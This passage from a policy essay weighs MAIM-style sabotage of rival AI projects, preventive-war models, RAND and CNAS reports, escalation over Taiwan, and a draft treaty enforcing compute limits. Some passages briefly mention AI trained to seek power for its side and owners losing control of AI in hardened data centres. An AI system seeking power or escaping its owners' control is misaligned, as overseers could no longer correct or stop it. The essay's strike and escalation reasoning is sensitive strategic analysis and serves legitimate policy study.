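Covert sabotage and cyberattacks may not keep working. *Against racing to AGI* warns that countries will guard their AI projects better as the stakes rise, perhaps using large numbers of AIs to find and fix weaknesses in their software. If these methods failed, only missiles would be left, and a government that had lost track of its rival's best system might fire them at the wrong data centre. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is temporary and hope it would hold for some years, until states can reach an agreement they can verify. Sabotage and cyberattacks therefore have to remain effective until then.

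### The will to use them

Wildeford and Delaney's most important objection is that the victim's threats of retaliation might deter an attack meant to enforce MAIM. The Trump administration said in its 2018 review of nuclear policy that the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A Chinese government thinking of sabotaging an American AI project would have to consider that risk, which would be even greater if it used missiles. It might prefer the risk of American domination in the future to the risk of nuclear war now. If American leaders expect China to make that choice, the threat of sabotage won't deter them.

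Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, RAND's commentary on the original paper, also found the threat hard to believe. As Mazarr later summarised their case, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This may overstate the difficulty, since several dozen targets were enough in the delay model, but several dozen strikes on a nuclear power's territory would still be a larger act of war than any such power has ever suffered.

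Hendrycks and Khoja think attitudes would change as governments came to understand the stakes. They remark that many people in 1930 would have found mutual assured destruction absurd. They also see sabotage as self-defence against the real aggression, the bid for superintelligence. Governments may well come to agree, but Fuhrmann and Kreps's evidence that frightened governments attack despite the danger comes only from cases where the target had no nuclear weapons.

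The reply that ambiguous red lines can deter makes the problem worse. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the American threat of nuclear retaliation as a vague warning that works, and they note that no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. The same warning could cover a cyberattack on the largest AI data centres or the power stations that supply them. If it is as effective as they say, it should also deter the more severe steps on their escalation ladder.

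Covert sabotage partly avoids this, since nobody can retaliate against an unknown attacker. Wildeford and Delaney saw the difficulty of tracing AI-assisted attacks as a weakness of MAIM, because nuclear deterrence depends on knowing who attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM doesn't require this, since a country can fear sabotage without knowing who would commit it. That is a good answer if the sabotage is meant only to stop a project, but they also say that early attacks would tell a rival it had crossed a line. This works only if the rival understands that it was attacked, and why. Sabotage as well hidden as Stuxnet can delay a project, but its victims may blame their own engineers and carry on.

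### Assurance that restraint will be safe

A rival may not hold back even if it believes the threat. Rehman and colleagues argued that a government that stops its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it might as well risk continuing. This overstates the case if the threat covers only recursive self-improvement, because a country that forgoes it keeps its chips and their other uses, and could lose both in an attack. The argument is much stronger if the threat covers all large clusters, since a country that complied would then give up most of what it would lose in an attack.

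A government that holds back also has to worry about what its rival will do next. Hendrycks and Khoja say that Russia would not be reassured by American promises to use a superintelligence peacefully. That seems right, but Russia would have just as little reason to trust American promises to leave its projects alone if it stays behind the line, or not to cross the line in secret. MAIM partly solves this problem because each side can still sabotage the other if the other cheats, so neither has to rely on good faith. This works only between countries that can do each other similar damage. A country with a weak AI industry has little to lose from sabotage, and Hendrycks and Khoja think that a state such as Russia might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models.

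Promises would be more useful if others could check them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses guarantees enforced by the chips themselves. One would ensure that AI development leaves the balance of power among major states roughly unchanged. A weaker one would allow the balance to shift but rule out AI work that threatens another state's sovereignty, above all by undermining its nuclear deterrent. The weaker guarantee addresses the main fear behind MAIM fairly well, since a country that can still retaliate against an attack has less reason to panic about falling behind. Delaney suggests that the United States could also build a rule into its AI systems against helping to overthrow foreign governments, though he expects it to be reluctant to restrict itself. A superintelligence might also let its owner break any such promise without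 consequences.

*Against racing to AGI* adds that MAIM depends on all the main governments sharing the beliefs behind it. An American president who sees a new data centre as ordinary business may not realise that Beijing sees it as a bid for dominance. The paper also warns that a long standoff might produce AI that seeks power, because each country would want systems trained to strongly favour its own side, police its rivals and push back against them. It leaves open whether this risk would outweigh the benefit of more time for safety research, partly because countries would train AI to serve their own interests anyway.

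### Attacking first on uncertain evidence

Nuclear deterrence requires little intelligence about the rival, because each superpower kept enough weapons safe from attack to strike back afterwards. According to Wildeford and Delaney, the threat also works because a nuclear attack is unmistakable, the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it, and retaliation is very likely to get through. A government that doubts its radar can wait for more evidence, as long as its forces can survive an attack. It can still retaliate once it knows the attack is real, and the other side, expecting this, doesn't attack.

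Under MAIM, the government that feels threatened has to attack first, while the rival's project is still unfinished and has harmed nobody. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this. They call MAIM pre-emption, not retaliation, and say that critics shouldn't judge it by the standards of MAD. Such an attack would usually be called preventive, since a pre-emptive attack answers an assault that seems imminent, and a country training an AI may have no plans to attack anyone. Their reply does rebut several of Wildeford and Delaney's comparisons. For example, a government that attacks first doesn't need forces that can survive an attack on them. But attacking first also gives up the main advantage of retaliation, which is that leaders can wait before acting.

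Suppose that one in twenty large AI projects is a real bid for superintelligence. A rival's spies recognise nine in ten real bids, but they also mistake one in ten harmless projects for a bid. Of 1,000 projects, 50 are real bids, and the spies raise the alarm over 45 of them. They also raise it over 95 of the 950 harmless projects. A government that attacked after every alarm would therefore hit a harmless project in 95 of 140 attacks, or about two times in three. It could insist on stronger evidence, but it would then miss more real bids. The numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever real bids are rare.

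Arnold shows how this could escalate. Each side knows that the other may mistake its projects for a bid and attack, so each has a reason to strike first and knows that the other does too. Rehman and colleagues warned that this could create "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr adds that a country close to superintelligence might rush to finish before anyone could stop it, because the finished system could prevent an attack. Its rival would expect this and have even less time to check its evidence.

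Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their measures would make a disorderly rush to sabotage more predictable. They are right that a rival's superintelligence would alarm a government even if nobody had proposed MAIM. Clear warnings and remote data centres could make a bad situation safer, but countries could adopt both without endorsing MAIM. MAIM also calls for each government to prepare to attack and to leave its own projects open to attack, and this readiness gives the other side less time to think. The fair comparison is between MAIM and a policy that keeps the safety measures without the threat of sabotage.

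They also compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, which they described in September 2025 as ongoing. The comparison has become less convincing because Iran has blocked most inspections, and MAIM cannot last without them.

Some of this danger depends on whether governments believe that AI can defeat nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. If he is right, and leaders know it, a country that falls behind still has its nuclear deterrent and can wait. Rendall and colleagues warn that an unjustified fear of a disarming attack could still make a government quick to act in a crisis.

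### Putting numbers on the prediction

Delaney wrote his IAPS review after the reply by Hendrycks and Khoja and considered both sides. He reduces MAIM to three premises, assuming that the United States leads and China does the sabotage. The first is that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence, and he puts this at about 70%. The second is that China sabotages American AI enough to delay it by at least six months, which he puts at about 60% if the first premise holds. The third is that the United States backs down to avoid a world war, which he also puts at about 60% if the first two hold. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three premises hold.

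So he thinks the standoff probably won't end as the original paper predicts. Each probability would have to be about 80% for that ending to be more likely than not. His figures also imply, though he doesn't calculate it, a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China seriously sabotages American AI and the United States refuses to back down. On these figures, sabotage would lead to a settlement 60% of the time and a confrontation 40% of the time.

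Suppose, as in the worked example, that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 20% and that a settlement removes a quarter of it, or 5 percentage points. A 25% chance of a settlement is then worth about 1.3 points. Suppose also that one in five confrontations leads to nuclear war. A 17% chance of a confrontation then adds about 3.4 points to the risk of war, which someone who counts deaths would weigh as a loss of about 2 points. For that person, the standoff does more harm than good unless fewer than about one in eight confrontations lead to nuclear war. Someone who cares mainly about future generations would put the loss at less than 0.2 points and prefer the standoff.

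The calculation compares a world in which China sabotages American AI with one in which it doesn't, so it can't settle whether governments should follow the paper's advice. If China would attack anyway, the advice might make a settlement more likely, and even someone who wishes the standoff had never begun might then have reason to follow it. Delaney makes a similar point about values. People who think nobody can make superintelligence safe without a long pause may accept some risk of escalation to get one, while people who expect a nuclear winter to be bad enough will want above all to avoid provoking a war.

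### Relying on resilience instead

Two of the three RAND critics have since helped to develop alternatives. One of them, Karl Mueller, wrote *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) with David Frelinger. They propose that the United States prepare to get through the arrival of AGI safely, whoever reaches it first, by making its AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter new weapons that rivals build with AI. They took the idea from the Cold War developments that made the nuclear rivalry more stable. A country that can withstand an attack has less reason to strike first, and its rival gains less by striking.

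Under the Rideout strategy, the United States would try neither to win the race nor to slow it down, so it would give up the hope of a lasting lead, which attracts many American officials, and the chance to stop a dangerous foreign project by force. But it would avoid having to decide, on poor evidence, whether to attack a nuclear power. It could also leave decisions for later, which is valuable if nobody yet knows what AGI will do and the important decisions can wait.

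Mazarr calls his version Resilient Equilibrium. Unlike under MAIM, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Since neither would fully trust the promise, the United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI and keep investing enough to stay level. Above all, it would disperse, hide and defend its data centres and protect the rest of society against AI-assisted attacks. Mazarr thinks MAIM is based on a misunderstanding of the Cold War. In his view, the certainty of retaliation kept the peace, and he wants to recreate that certainty. MAIM would instead make a standing policy of striking first, which nuclear strategists tried to rule out.

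Mazarr's argument depends heavily on superintelligence arriving in many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no country gets a sudden chance to dominate the rest. He expects this because discoveries would still need testing, and factories would still have to make the new weapons. If so, governments would have time to catch up and little reason to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. If they are right, a country that had promised not to interfere might watch a rival take control of the world, and staying level could become impossible when it mattered most. Mazarr admits that his scheme could fail even if he is right about the technology, because a leader who wrongly expects a sudden leap may still attack.

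Concealing and dispersing data centres is also in tension with Mazarr's wish for the United States to be open about its posture, because it makes it harder for other countries to see that the United States is keeping its word. A Chinese official who thought in MAIM's terms could easily mistake the new defences for preparations to seek AI dominance. Protection works best if both governments adopt the same strategy, or at least understand which one the other has adopted.

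Both alternatives also let AI development continue. Mazarr's protections include research on keeping AI under human control, and he expects early accidents to be serious but separate. People who share Yudkowsky's fear will think this gives up too much, because a data centre hardened against foreign attack would also be harder for outsiders to shut down if its owners lost control of the AI inside.

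## When fear of a rival's AI could lead to war

A government might attack a rival's AI project, even without a doctrine of sabotage such as MAIM, if it fears what the rival will do with the finished system and believes it is losing its chance to prevent this. Political scientists have long studied such attacks as preventive wars, and one of their models specifies fairly precisely when a rational government would start one.

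### Why a weakening state might fight now

War is puzzling if governments are rational, because it destroys things that both sides want. Two countries that agree on each side's chance of winning could divide what they are disputing in proportion to those chances and avoid fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons why they may fail to do so. Governments bluff and hide their strength, so they may disagree about who would win. They may also be unable to trust each other to keep a deal that suits both of them today.

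Preventive war comes from this lack of trust. A rising state can promise to stay generous, but once it is stronger it will be able to demand more, and nobody can make it keep that promise. Its weakening rival foresees this and may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. In Fearon's account, the weakening state fears the peace terms it will have to accept, not a later attack.

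In the model, two states divide a stake worth 1 every year, for ever. The weakening state would win a war with probability *p* if it fought this year and *p′* in any later year. It gives next year's share a weight of *δ* relative to this year's, and a war costs it *c*, measured in years' worth of the stake. The winner of a war keeps the whole stake for good, so fighting now is worth

*p* ÷ (1 − *δ*) − *c*

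If the weakening state holds back, the most it can receive this year is the whole stake, because the rising state has nothing more to offer. From next year on, the rising state leaves it only just enough to make a war not worth starting. Comparing the two, the weakening state attacks if

*p* − *δp′* > (1 − *δ*) + (1 − *δ*)²*c*

Fearon states this condition using the rising state's chances of winning, but this version is equivalent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weakening state's chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and that *δ* is 0.9. The left side is 0.41. If the state's losses from war equal one year's stake, the right side is 0.11 and the state attacks. If they equal fifty years' stakes, to represent nuclear retaliation, the right side is 0.60 and the state doesn't attack.

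Between those two costs the formula needs a correction, because it lets the rising state demand more than the whole stake, which is impossible. Uncorrected, it implies that the state would attack at any cost below 31. In this example, the rising state already takes everything from next year on when the cost, *c*, is 1. At higher costs, holding back is worth 1 and fighting is worth 5 − *c*, so the state attacks only if a war costs less than 4.

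Nuclear retaliation would not be certain. If an ordinary war counts as a loss of 1 and nuclear retaliation would add 50, the expected loss from attacking reaches 4 when the chance of retaliation is 6%. A government would attack if it put this chance at 5%, but not if it put it at 10%. Nobody can estimate such a chance that precisely, so two equally rational governments could easily make opposite decisions.

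The decline also has to be large. If the state's chance of winning fell only from 0.5 to 0.45, it would not attack even if the war itself did no damage. The model therefore interests people who expect AI to change the balance of power suddenly. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong forum post, applies Fearon's two reasons to the period before one state develops superintelligence. It concludes that they create a significant risk of war, mainly because neither side could trust a deal.

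### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that a war settles the dispute permanently, whereas the delay model suggests that bombing data centres would gain only roughly one to five years. Suppose a strike let the weakening state keep its half of the stake for three more years before its decline began. Those years would be worth about 1.4, and after losing 1 to the war the state would be left with about 0.4, whereas holding back is worth 1. Attacking would then be a mistake even in the first case, where war does less damage.

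The model also assumes that the worst peace leaves a state with nothing. Some leaders might fear something much worse from a rival's superintelligence, such as the destruction of their country. If they counted this as a loss of 50, the same as nuclear retaliation, and were certain it would happen next year, holding back would be worth −44. A war that was sure to stop the project would be worth −40 even if it brought nuclear retaliation, so they would attack. This result holds only if they put the chance of destruction above about 91% and the war ends the danger permanently. Yudkowsky is confident enough about the danger to meet the first condition, but it is much harder to see how a strike could end the danger permanently.

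The model assumes that each state knows exactly how strong the other is, but real governments don't, and they often can't correct each other's mistakes. Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Japan's leaders had excellent intelligence on Russian weaknesses and rated their own chances of winning as even, while the Russians expected to win easily and refused to compromise. Japan could not explain how it planned to win without making the plan less likely to work. AI could create many such secrets. For example, a country that proved it could break into its rival's command systems would also show the rival what to repair.

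Statements of resolve don't solve this problem, because a government that is bluffing can make them too. In July 1914, Russian diplomats warned that they would not accept an Austrian attack on Serbia, but the German foreign secretary expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Fearon proves that in a simple bargaining game, statements that carry no penalty change neither what one side demands nor the risk of war. To be believed, a government has to do something that a bluffing government would be less willing to do, such as mobilising troops, and this can itself make war more likely. A coalition that announced it would bomb illegal data centres would have the same difficulty being believed.

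Fearon mentions two developments that would make a preventive war unnecessary. In the first, the weakening state finds a way to commit itself to fighting later. Its rival could not then exploit its new strength, because it would know that excessive demands would mean war. A nuclear force that can survive an attack provides some of this commitment. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that AGI will not change this. A state could never realistically test a plan to destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons at once, and the rival could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, or find other ways to deliver them. So even a country with a huge lead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear power.

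The second is that the rising state gives away some of its new strength. European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains, which reduced the incentive to attack them. A country ahead in AI could similarly share its best models with its rival or sell it more chips. That would make a preventive attack less attractive but would also spread a technology that may be dangerous no matter who has it.

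### Which beliefs make an attack likely

The most direct study of preventive war over AI is RAND's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025). It considers three scenarios in which the prospect of AGI might lead to war, treating the question as political and assuming that technical progress continues. Its framework has four main variables, and a later version of the study sets them out in a passage that Clark (2025), an Anthropic co-founder, reproduces in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*.

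The first factor is the kind of shift in power that leaders expect. A country that was behind would have time to catch up if AGI spread slowly through the economy and the armed forces, but it might not if AI systems improved themselves and changed the military balance within months. The second is how well an attack would work. A project that depends on a few giant data centres is a tempting target, so the study suggests dispersing and hardening them and building spares. The third is the harm an attack would bring on the attacker, which for China and the United States includes the danger of nuclear retaliation. The fourth is whether leaders think a conflict with the rival is coming anyway, since they would then have less reason to wait. That conflict could be a war or a series of unreasonable demands once the rival is stronger.

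According to the study, attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. The danger rises further if they expect the change to be fast and the first country to keep its lead. To risk a war, they would also have to believe that force can prevent the shift in power without starting a general war that would be just as bad for them. Few leaders are likely to hold all these beliefs at once, which fits the study's conclusion that the chance of war is low in absolute terms.

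A more surprising conclusion is that a state is relatively more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop someone else from getting one. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the later version, repeats this finding but refers to preventive attacks, which include single raids that don't lead to war. One possible explanation comes from Fearon's model. A state with the only AGI might have a 0.9 chance of winning a war now and a 0.5 chance once its rival caught up. With the other numbers unchanged, it would attack if a war cost less than 8, twice the limit for the weakening state in the first example. A state with AGI also knows what the technology can do, while a state that is behind must act on a prediction.

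The MAIM paper focuses mainly on the risk that the country behind will attack the leader. If the RAND study is right, the leader, at present probably the United States, may be the greater danger. American officials who hope that reaching AGI first will make their country safe should therefore consider whether they might then be tempted to attack China when it was a year or two from reaching AGI too.

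Evidence from exercises with human players is mixed. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game about the AI race in which teams play governments and companies. Governments that see themselves falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative system, and the game's developers say this concern has grown over time. The RAND study considers this kind of attack less likely, but players in a game lose nothing if a war goes badly. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises on the arrival of AGI. Players who thought AGI gave an advantage to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive American response. That response would have required cutting short the government's usual procedures, during which somebody might notice that the evidence was wrong.

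Clark thinks that telling leaders how powerful AI may become prepares them for it, but may also make them readier to attack a country that seems close to building it. He doesn't consider this a decisive reason for government advisers to stay silent, but it matters which danger they describe. A leader who believes that superintelligence will let its owner rule the world has a reason to stop the rival's project and continue the one at home. If leaders believe instead that it will kill everyone, they have a reason to stop both projects, and can make the rival a more attractive offer. Yudkowsky wants leaders to hold the second belief, but some of those who listen to him may take away only the first, since both begin with the claim that AI will soon be immensely powerful.

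False beliefs could also start a war. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, regardless of what it can actually do.

RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a Spanish notice of another RAND paper, says uncertainty about AGI might strengthen the pressure on leaders to attack but might also discourage them from taking great risks against a vague and distant danger. Sarah Kreps thinks the period of uncertainty before AGI is the most dangerous, and that a faster and more open race could shorten it. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, in effect argues that speed is the problem, because countries and companies in a hurry take less care over safety. Kreps's proposal also requires rivals to be open with each other during the race, when they have the most to hide.

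### Cuba, and reasons to expect restraint

Rendall and colleagues point out that states have often gone to war to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, but they give several reasons to doubt that this will happen over AI. Superintelligence exists only in theory, and politicians with no experience of it may dismiss it as science fiction. The same complacency that leads them to neglect the danger of losing control of AI makes them less likely to bomb a rival over it. They may also conclude that they couldn't eliminate a rival's programme by hacking or bombing. Finally, the two countries with the most advanced AI both have nuclear weapons.

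Most of these reasons could disappear as AI improves. According to the paper, war would be especially likely if the other side's best systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. Leaders would then have the evidence they now lack. In the delay model, destroying compute at that point would delay superintelligence by at most three years, but a frightened government might attack without working this out.

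The United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that it might do so again. Kennedy confronted the Soviet Union over missiles it had placed in Cuba but not fired, even though both sides had nuclear weapons. The crisis is good evidence that leaders will sometimes run enormous risks to stop a shift in power, but weaker evidence that they would start with a bombing raid. Kennedy's advisers considered air strikes, but he chose a naval blockade, which gave Khrushchev time to reconsider. The Soviet Union then withdrew the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey.

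A similar settlement over AI would be harder to reach. American aircraft had photographed the missiles in Cuba, and American ships could watch them leave. A government that agreed to stop a dangerous training run could let inspectors see the chips being switched off, but it could not easily prove that it had kept no copy of the model. There is also no obvious equivalent to a blockade. The closest is cutting off a country's supply of chips, but that works slowly, and a government that thinks it has only months left may not wait.

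Rendall and colleagues also question whether the race that might cause such a war exists. China does not obviously act as if it is trying to reach superintelligence first, and they think most of the talk of a race comes from the United States. If American leaders act on this talk, China may feel it has to start racing. The danger of war would then come partly from a fear that was at first unfounded.

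### The CNAS report and its headlines

The August 2026 CNAS report shows how this way of thinking has entered policy debate in Washington. Its lead author, Jacob Stokes, assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and examines four phases of the rivalry: both countries pursue AGI, one is about to build it, only one has it, and both have it. The summary warns that AGI would not automatically give its owner dominance, because the owner would still have to turn it into wealth and military power at a reasonable cost, which might not always be possible. It also describes AGI as a rising priority in China but not the main goal of the country's AI researchers.

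Its nine recommendations include the exercise mentioned earlier, which would examine when and how Washington might intervene to prevent a Chinese AGI. Others are to set up diplomatic channels with China, monitor progress towards AGI, and prepare to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first. None of the nine is for the United States to carry out bombing.

Stokes did write that the American government should consider extreme actions if China made a surprise breakthrough. These included strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI, and possibly preventive strikes before China had built one. American agencies would need to work out which sites to hit, which weapons to use and what the strikes might lead to. TechRadar's headline presented this last resort, meant for an unlikely emergency, as advice for today.

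The exercise is reasonable to defend, because a government that has never studied an attack may imagine that it would be quick and limited. American officials who studied a strike on China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964 learned how little it would achieve, and an exercise might teach their successors the same lesson about data centres. But it could also produce a list of targets and officers who know how to hit them, which would make an attack easier to order in a crisis.

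Some Chinese officials may read the proposal as Global Times did. In the RAND study's terms, they might conclude that conflict is more likely whatever they do, which would give them a stronger reason to hide their data centres or prepare their own attack. Proposing the exercise privately would have given them less to react to, but it would also have prevented American voters and foreign experts from criticising the idea.

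The report acknowledges that its four phases may blur together, because AGI might arrive gradually and perhaps without anyone outside the project seeing it. This would make any intervention hard to time. A president who had decided to strike just before China reached AGI might not know whether that moment was still years away or had already passed.

### When several governments can each decide to attack

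The danger of a mistaken attack grows with the number of governments able to launch one. Suppose five states are each watching a foreign AI project that is in fact harmless, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging that it must attack. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%, which leaves a 41% chance that at least one makes the mistake. With ten states, that chance would be 65%.

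The "unilateralist's curse" arises when any member of a group can act alone. The outcome then depends on whichever member is most inclined to act, even if the others are more sensible. Rendall and colleagues apply the idea to AI development, where the least cautious developer may decide what happens to everyone. It applies equally to attacks on AI, because one government can strike a data centre even if all the others hold back.

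The 41% assumes that the five judge independently, which they probably wouldn't, because allies share intelligence and governments read the same news and test results. If all five relied on one source and reached the same judgement, the chance of a mistaken attack would be only 10%, though all five would then be mistaken together. A government that judges an attack necessary may also not dare to launch it, or may lack the means to reach the target. So 41% looks too high for most cases, but these reasons don't remove the effect.

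Requiring several governments to agree would reduce the risk considerably. The table keeps the assumption of independence and adds an invented 70% chance that each state would recognise a dangerous project.

| Votes needed to attack | Chance of attacking a harmless project | Chance of attacking a dangerous one |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 41% | More than 99% |
| Two of five | 8% | 97% |
| Three of five | 1% | 84% |

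On these figures, requiring a second vote removes most of the false alarms and has little downside. But a vote binds only governments that accept it. A state that feared for its survival might attack even if it lost the vote, and a rival that held one of the five votes would vote against an attack on itself.

Wrongly attacking a rival's AI project is also harder to correct than wrongly waiting. A government that waits can look at the evidence again next month, unless the project succeeds in the meantime. An attack cannot be undone, and the country that was bombed will probably not care that the attacker acted in good faith.

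### From a limited strike to a wider war

Even if an attacker intended to hit only data centres, the country under attack would see missiles or aircraft heading for dozens of places on its territory and would have to guess what came next. Some of the centres might also serve the armed forces, so striking them could look like an attempt to blind the country before a larger assault.

Each side might then gain by moving first. Fearon shows that no peaceful arrangement can hold if attacking first raises a country's chance of winning by more than the war's total damage to both sides, measured as a share of the value of what they are fighting over. One side would always do better by breaking the arrangement. Suppose a country wins with a probability of 0.6 if it attacks first and 0.4 if it waits. The difference is 0.2, so peace fails if the total damage would be less than a fifth of the value at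 stake. A nuclear war would do far more damage than that, but a brief exchange of strikes on data centres might not. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages this large have caused many wars. He thinks the advantage more often leaves less room for a deal, so that smaller misunderstandings are enough to start a war. Powell (2006) later argued that the same basic mechanism lies behind preventive and pre-emptive attacks.

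AI could make such misunderstandings more frequent. Rendall and colleagues warn that automated weapons may leave leaders less time to decide, and that enormous amounts of AI-generated information may make it harder to see what is happening. A government could also enter a confrontation because it does not know that secret cyberattacks have disabled its systems.

The fighting could easily reach Taiwan, where factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips. A country that had lost its data centres might try to stop its rival from getting replacement chips by blockading the island or destroying the factories. China also claims Taiwan, so the two rivals could go to war there for reasons unrelated to AI. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make such a war more likely by adding to existing tensions.

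Taiwan is hard to bargain over partly because its chip factories are themselves a source of power. Fearon describes the same problem between Finland and the Soviet Union in 1939, when the Finns refused to give up some small islands because they thought Stalin would use them to demand more. A compromise works better if the two sides can divide the prize into pieces too small to change the balance of power much, which is difficult with a few large factories.

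The results of war games about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, reposted on the website The Republic of Agora (2024), offer some evidence of what might follow. The Chinese invasion force faced defeat in twelve games, and in seven of those the Chinese team recommended using nuclear weapons. The American team then withdrew in two games and attacked China's nuclear forces in one, and China kept a foothold on the island in all three. In another, the Americans used nuclear weapons against Chinese military targets, and the situation returned to what it had been before the war. In the remaining three, they attacked Chinese cities, and the war became a global catastrophe.

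According to the account of the games, nobody can infer the probability of nuclear use from them, and a game that fully represented the political authorities might have gone differently. The games also begin with an invasion, not a raid on data centres. Still, they suggest how a country losing a conventional war might come to use nuclear weapons that neither side had planned to use. An exercise by the Heritage Foundation, an American conservative think tank, likewise found that limited nuclear war could emerge from an intense conventional war over Taiwan. Both sides might then have strong reasons to escalate further and equally strong reasons to avoid an unlimited nuclear war, a balance the foundation calls fragile.

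These steps help explain the chance of nuclear war after a strike in the earlier worked example. Suppose the attacked country retaliates by force four times in five, the exchange grows into a war over Taiwan half the time, and the losing side uses nuclear weapons in half of those wars. Multiplying these gives 20%, the figure used in that example. If leaders could stop the exchange from reaching Taiwan nine times in ten, the chance would fall to 4%. In May 2026 the American and Chinese leaders told their officials to set up a channel for talks on AI, according to CNAS. Such a channel would be most useful in the first hours after a strike, while the attacked government is still deciding how to respond.

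## Enforcing an international halt by force

Governments that feared such a war could agree to stop developing more capable AI. Each would then worry that the others were continuing in secret, and about countries that had not agreed. The most detailed plan for addressing these worries is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary that Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and two MIRI colleagues published in November 2025. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition and try to bring in every other country. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries paused, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years. They know that no government is ready to sign, and they offer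 their numbers as guesses for negotiators to revise.

### What the draft would limit

The limits count floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that chips perform during training.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in writing, and it may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
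| Above 10²³ FLOP, for further training of a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in August 2025, used about three times the maximum training compute. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded that limit. People could keep using them but could not train them much further.

A training run is hard to see from outside, so the draft also controls chips. Members would have to declare any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and house it at a monitored site within 120 days. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so nobody could do much training on a smaller hidden cluster. Owners would keep their chips, and big data centres could stay where they are. Every 90 days each government would submit an updated register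 of its clusters, listing their locations and the type and number of chips in each. Monitors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre, which is feasible because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

Inspectors would use cameras and power meters to check what the chips at monitored sites were doing. If they couldn't tell, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that it was not obvious that running existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Once running models could do so, inspectors would also have to monitor what people used them for, which might be impossible.

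The draft also bans some research, which would require keeping track of researchers. The compute needed for a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, in three years the largest permitted training run would achieve what takes about 27 times as much compute today.

A member that suspects a hidden cluster could request a challenge inspection, and the suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the coalition's Executive Council would first have to agree unanimously. Its only initial members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. The other would still have satellites, spies and whistleblowers, but it would have to guess what the refusal meant.

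### What members could do to a violator

The draft sets out a series of steps for a suspected breach:

1. The accuser notifies the accused, who must reply within 36 hours and explain within five days.
2. If this fails, the accuser can take the case to the Executive Council, which can gather evidence and propose remedies.
3. If the Council finds a breach, it can demand more monitoring, require the violator to give up hardware, or call for sanctions.
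4. Members can restrict trade, freeze assets, ban visas and appeal to the UN Security Council.
5. As a last resort, they can take "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by hackers, seizing chips and military attacks on AI hardware.

Members may skip the earlier steps in an emergency or when time is short, and time would probably seem short in almost any serious case. Any one member with "credible evidence" may also attack without the Council's permission, and the Council reviews the attack afterwards. Since the Council decides by consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against itself. Requiring a second vote would be an easy change, and in the earlier example of five states it prevented most mistaken attacks.

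Violations would be easier to prove than under MAIM. The draft treats anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation as trying to build superintelligence, so an accuser has to show only a project's size, not its purpose. But the head of the coalition's technical body can change the limits immediately, for up to 30 days, if waiting would be dangerous. A cluster that was legal when it was built could then become a violation overnight, which is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's wish for force that everyone can foresee and avoid.

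An attacker would have to publish its targets and the conditions for stopping. It could not use the attack to take territory or change a government, and it would have to limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". Members would promise not to retaliate against a measured attack that meets these rules. Countries that never joined would have made no such promise, yet the draft allows attacks on them too. A member could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment, and it could still be attacked afterwards.

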